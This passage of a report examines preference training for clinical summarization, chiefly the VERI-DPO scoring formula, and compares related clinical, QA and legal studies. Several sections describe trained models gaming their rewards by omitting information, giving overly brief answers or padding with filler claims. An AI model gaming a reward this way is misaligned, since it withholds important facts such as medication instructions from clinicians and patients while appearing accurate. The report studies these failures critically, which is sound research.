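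Liu and colleagues took 72 patients and 30 selections of notes from each. For each selection, the untrained summarizer wrote eight summaries, and a formula scored them:

U = A − 3B − 0.5C + 0.25 × min(n, 12) − 2 × (d × n) − 2 × M

A, B and C are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and n is their total. The fourth term rewards a summary for making more claims, up to 12. The last two terms penalize repetition and stock phrases that aren't about the patient; d is the repeated share of the text, and M is the number of such phrases.

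Two summaries of the same notes become a training pair only if they meet four conditions:

- The chosen summary scores at least two points higher.
- The two differ by no more than six claims.
- The chosen summary has at most two claims labeled contradicted and at most one high-confidence flag.
- The rejected summary has at least one high-confidence flag.

These rules produced 1,513 pairs from 2,160 selections of notes. The chosen summaries averaged 0.5 claims labeled contradicted, compared with 4.8 in the rejected ones.

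The verifier's high-confidence flags are unreliable. In tests on other patients, about 29% of the claims it flagged were actually contradicted (precision), and it flagged about 18% of all contradicted claims (recall). About 8% of all claims were contradicted, so among 1,000 claims the verifier would flag about 50, of which about 14 would be real contradictions, and would miss about 66 others.

Such flags can still help compare whole summaries. Suppose two summaries make 18 claims each, and one has six contradictions while the other has none. If the verifier's mistakes were independent, the flawed summary would get more flags than the other about 59% of the time and fewer about 16% of the time, and they would tie otherwise. The method also uses all the verifier's labels and requires a clear gap in scores, which should make the choice more reliable.

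Combining many labels corrects only random mistakes. An automated verifier, like a human rater, can always miss a certain kind of distortion, such as a dropped "probably". The chosen summary may then contain that distortion, and training will make it more likely.

### Why counting errors rewards omission

The simplest way to build preference pairs from a claim checker would be to choose the summary with fewer errors, but this can favor a summary with fewer supported claims. For example, it would choose a summary with only four claims, all supported, over one with eight supported claims, one contradicted claim and one unaddressed claim. Neither summary in this example contains repetition or stock phrases.

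| Measure | Longer summary | Shorter summary | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted or unaddressed claims | 2 | 0 | Shorter |
| Score per claim, without the reward for more claims | 0.45 | 1.00 | Shorter |
| VERI-DPO's formula | 7.0 | 5.0 | Longer |

The longer summary scores 8 − 3 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 7.0 under the formula, and the shorter one scores 4 + 1 = 5.0. Judged by error count alone, the shorter summary is better, even though it contains half as many true statements. A summarizer trained on choices made this way could improve by saying less, and an empty summary would count as perfect because it contains no errors.

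However, VERI-DPO would discard this pair. The longer summary leads by the required two points, and the lengths differ by the permitted six claims, but the rejected summary must contain a claim that the verifier flags as contradicted. The shorter summary has no contradicted claims, so it could be rejected only if the verifier flagged one by mistake. The rules therefore make it harder for a summary to win by leaving out information, but they never reject a summary just because it is incomplete.

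The formula also rewards some omissions. Below 12 claims, each supported claim adds 1.25 points and each contradicted one subtracts 2.75, so cutting a passage with one contradicted claim and two supported ones would raise the score by 0.25. Above 12 claims, where the reward for length stops growing, the same cut would raise it by a full point. The starting model's test summaries averaged about 18 claims, so the larger gain probably applies in most cases.

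A fabrication gets a mild penalty if the verifier labels it unaddressed. The penalty is 0.25 points if the summary has fewer than 12 claims and 0.5 if it has more. Two such fabrications and one supported claim could therefore be added to a summary with 14 claims without lowering its score.

More importantly, the score weights every supported claim equally. Replacing "She should not restart lisinopril before a blood test" with "She went home on day 5" would not change it. Liu and colleagues use "coverage" for the amount of checkable information in a summary, whether or not it is important. A summarizer could therefore score well on their measure while omitting the most important instruction.

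### Fewer contradictions by both automated judges

The researchers tested the trained summarizer on 120 selections of notes from 20 new patients. The verifier checked the claims, as did GPT-4o, which had no role in the training.

| Summarizer | Contradicted, verifier | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
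| Trained only to imitate chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight drafts, picked by the verifier | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The contradiction rate fell by 82% according to the verifier and by 45% according to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result is more trustworthy because the summarizer was trained on the verifier's labels. However, the two judges used different passages, so their rates are not strictly comparable. VERI-DPO's summaries were also longer and contained more supported claims, so the improvement did not come from including less information.

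Two researchers who specialize in clinical text then each compared the same 50 pairs of summaries, for a total of 100 assessments. They had the same notes as the summarizers but didn't know which system had written each summary.

| Question | VERI-DPO better | Starting model better | Tie or other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual faithfulness | 56 | 18 | 26 |
| Preservation of medically important information | 47 | 20 | 33 |
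| Better draft overall | 51 | 19 | 30 |

Excluding ties and other answers, the two specialists preferred VERI-DPO 76% of the time on faithfulness and 70% on preserving information. They gave the same answer in 58% to 64% of pairs, depending on the question. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.36 and 0.41, which is modest for specialists who could consult the source.

The two researchers' answers on preserving information are the study's only direct evidence about omissions, since the verifier and GPT-4o could judge only claims that a summary made. The researchers had no list of facts to check, and neither was a practicing clinician. They may also have assumed the longer summaries were more complete, as raters in other studies seem to have done. GPT-4o counted more supported claims in the longer summaries, which suggests that some of the extra length was useful but doesn't show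 whether the summaries included the important facts.

A larger test gave a much smaller improvement. On 1,000 patients from a later collection of records at the same hospital, the share of claims that GPT-4o labeled contradicted fell from 11.2% to 10.2%. The share it labeled unaddressed, which includes many fabrications, fell from 7.2% to 4.8%. The number of claims per summary stayed at about ten. After training, 54.4% of summaries still contained at least one claim labeled contradicted, down from 58.5%. The researchers had fixed every detail of this test in advance and did not adapt the summarizer to the new records, so this test is probably the better guide to what a hospital could expect.

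### What happened without the coverage controls

Liu and colleagues also trained summarizers on pairs built with some of the rules removed. The table gives averages over three training runs for each version.

| Pairs used for training | Claims in chosen minus rejected summary | Contradicted, verifier | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | +0.13 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
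| No controls on coverage or repetition | −1.56 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| No rules on contradicted claims or flags | +0.37 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| Random choices | −0.09 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |

Without the controls, the researchers ranked summaries by their score per claim, the second measure in the earlier example. The shorter summary in that example would then win, and the pair could enter the training data if the verifier flagged the longer one's contradiction. In the actual pairs, the chosen summaries also made fewer claims than the rejected ones, by about 1.6. The summarizer trained on these pairs included fewer supported facts and repeated itself five times as much.

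The verifier's contradiction rate barely reflected this, rising only from 1.3% to 1.6%. A developer who tracked only that rate would have thought the two summarizers nearly equal. Still, even without controls, the summaries contained slightly more supported claims than the starting model's, so the incentive to omit did not lead to very short summaries here. The researchers removed the repetition and coverage controls together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

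The rules on high-confidence flags seem to have mattered little. Without them, summaries had more supported claims and about the same contradiction rate, according to GPT-4o. The useful information came from comparing whole summaries, and the flags, which had a precision of 0.29, may not have been needed.

### Learning from corrected summaries

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026), Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues built preference pairs by correcting summaries instead of selecting among them. Llama-3.1-8B turned hospital course summaries into plain-language instructions for patients. A detector marked possible hallucinations, and the model revised the marked text, repeating the process if necessary. The revised version became the chosen summary and the original the rejected one. DPO then trained the model to write summaries closer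 to the revised version on the first attempt.

One of the two detectors tested, MedCAT, matches medical terms in the summary with those in the source. The other is a language model that follows a clinical guide to types of error. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced each summary counted its errors and scored its relevance, which usually means whether it selects the important content.

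| Method | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the language-model detector | 17 | 5 | 3.95 |
| DPO on revisions made with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 3.90 |

DPO cut total errors from 29 to 15. The entire reduction came from unsupported facts, while contradicted facts stayed at eight. This is odd, because the revisions had mainly corrected contradictions. The counts are small, so chance may explain part of the pattern. But total errors can fall even when training hasn't reduced one type, and a contradicted instruction could be the most dangerous error in a patient's summary.

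Seethakantha and colleagues did not count omissions, but training might be expected to reduce them because the revision instructions also called for adding clinically important information that the draft had left out. A chosen summary could therefore differ from its rejected partner by an added fact as well as a deleted error. Relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 after training, which is consistent with fewer omissions.

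However, the revisions with the fewest errors also had the lowest relevance scores. Total errors fell from 31 without a detector to 22 with the language-model detector, while relevance fell from 4.20 to 3.95. Removing marked text may have also removed some useful content. But the drop in relevance is small, and relevance can also fall when a summary includes more unimportant material. Checking the summaries against fact lists written by clinicians, like those described earlier, would show which explanation is right.

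### Saying too little or too much

Training against errors has made other models say less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a question-answering study with no human raters in its reward, reports that the model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief answers. Rewarding answers that beat the original model's in pairwise comparisons by an AI judge did not restore the missing detail. The researchers suspect that the longer answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept choosing the short ones. Rewarding the number of claims produced longer answers but increased the risk of error.

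A direct penalty for omissions works when developers know what a text should contain. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026), a model used a checklist of 12 findings to record what chest X-rays showed, and training led it to leave some findings out. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to 0.25 times the share of findings missing. With the penalty, every record listed all 12 findings, about two more than without it. Hospital stays vary too much for such a short list to cover what their summaries should contain.

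Rewarding more claims can lead a model to pad its text with true but unnecessary statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy and number of supported facts both rose after researchers rewarded detail. But its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's, and many of the added facts had little to do with the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward used in a similar method rises with the number of such filler claims. VERI-DPO's formula gives a point for every supported claim, so it could also encourage padding. In Mrs. K.'s summary, a few lines of normal test results would raise the score and make the lisinopril instruction harder to find.

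Developers can instead reward a model for including the particular facts that a summary ought to contain. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a clinical model trained with rewards for both completeness and factual grounding. GPT-5 judged that the trained model's notes had fewer omissions and hallucinations than the starting model's. This method addresses the incentive to omit most directly, but its evaluation relied on another model, and the tests by Fox and colleagues showed that models can be much worse at detecting missing facts than added ones.

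### Legal summarizers and commercial products

Preference training has had mixed results in summarizing court rulings. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) trained two small models to summarize decisions of Iceland's Supreme Court. An experienced attorney scored the summaries of 25 rulings from 1 to 5 for legal accuracy.

| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After training with a reward model |
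|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.04 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| GPT-SW3, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.68 | 1.96 | 2.56 |

Preference training improved legal accuracy in only one of these three cases, although the paper's abstract reports that it improved accuracy. Summaries written by people scored 4.8. The DPO version of GPT-SW3 had the lowest accuracy, even though its wording overlapped most with the human summaries. Some of its summaries received full marks, but many others received very low ones, which Harðarson and colleagues attribute to the model learning the training examples too closely.

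The attorney found that the models usually identified the subject of the case and the court's decision but often left out key arguments and the statutes that decided the outcome. Some summaries also misstated which side had appealed. The researchers did not count these errors separately, so their scores don't show whether preference training made omissions more or less common. The models were also small and old, and one attorney provided nearly all the judgments.

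Another legal model, SaulLM, learned from preferences that a stronger AI model generated, according to *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026). This avoids paying for lawyers' time, but the legal model may pick up the stronger model's blind spots.

Much less is known about commercial products. The studies of hospital tools at Stanford, San Diego and Davis examined the tools' output and physicians' opinions of it, not how developers had trained the tools. Many products run on general-purpose models, and Lang and colleagues note that developers commonly train these on human feedback. Stanford's MedAgentBrief uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may reflect the preferences of raters who never saw a hospital record, even if Stanford collected no comparisons itself.

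Vendors could also train on physicians' edits to drafts, treating the edited note as chosen and the original as rejected. This would be cheap and would draw on expert knowledge of the patient. But any errors or omissions that the physician overlooked would remain in both versions. If a vendor also treated unedited drafts as approved, training would make the model more likely to repeat the errors that physicians missed in them.
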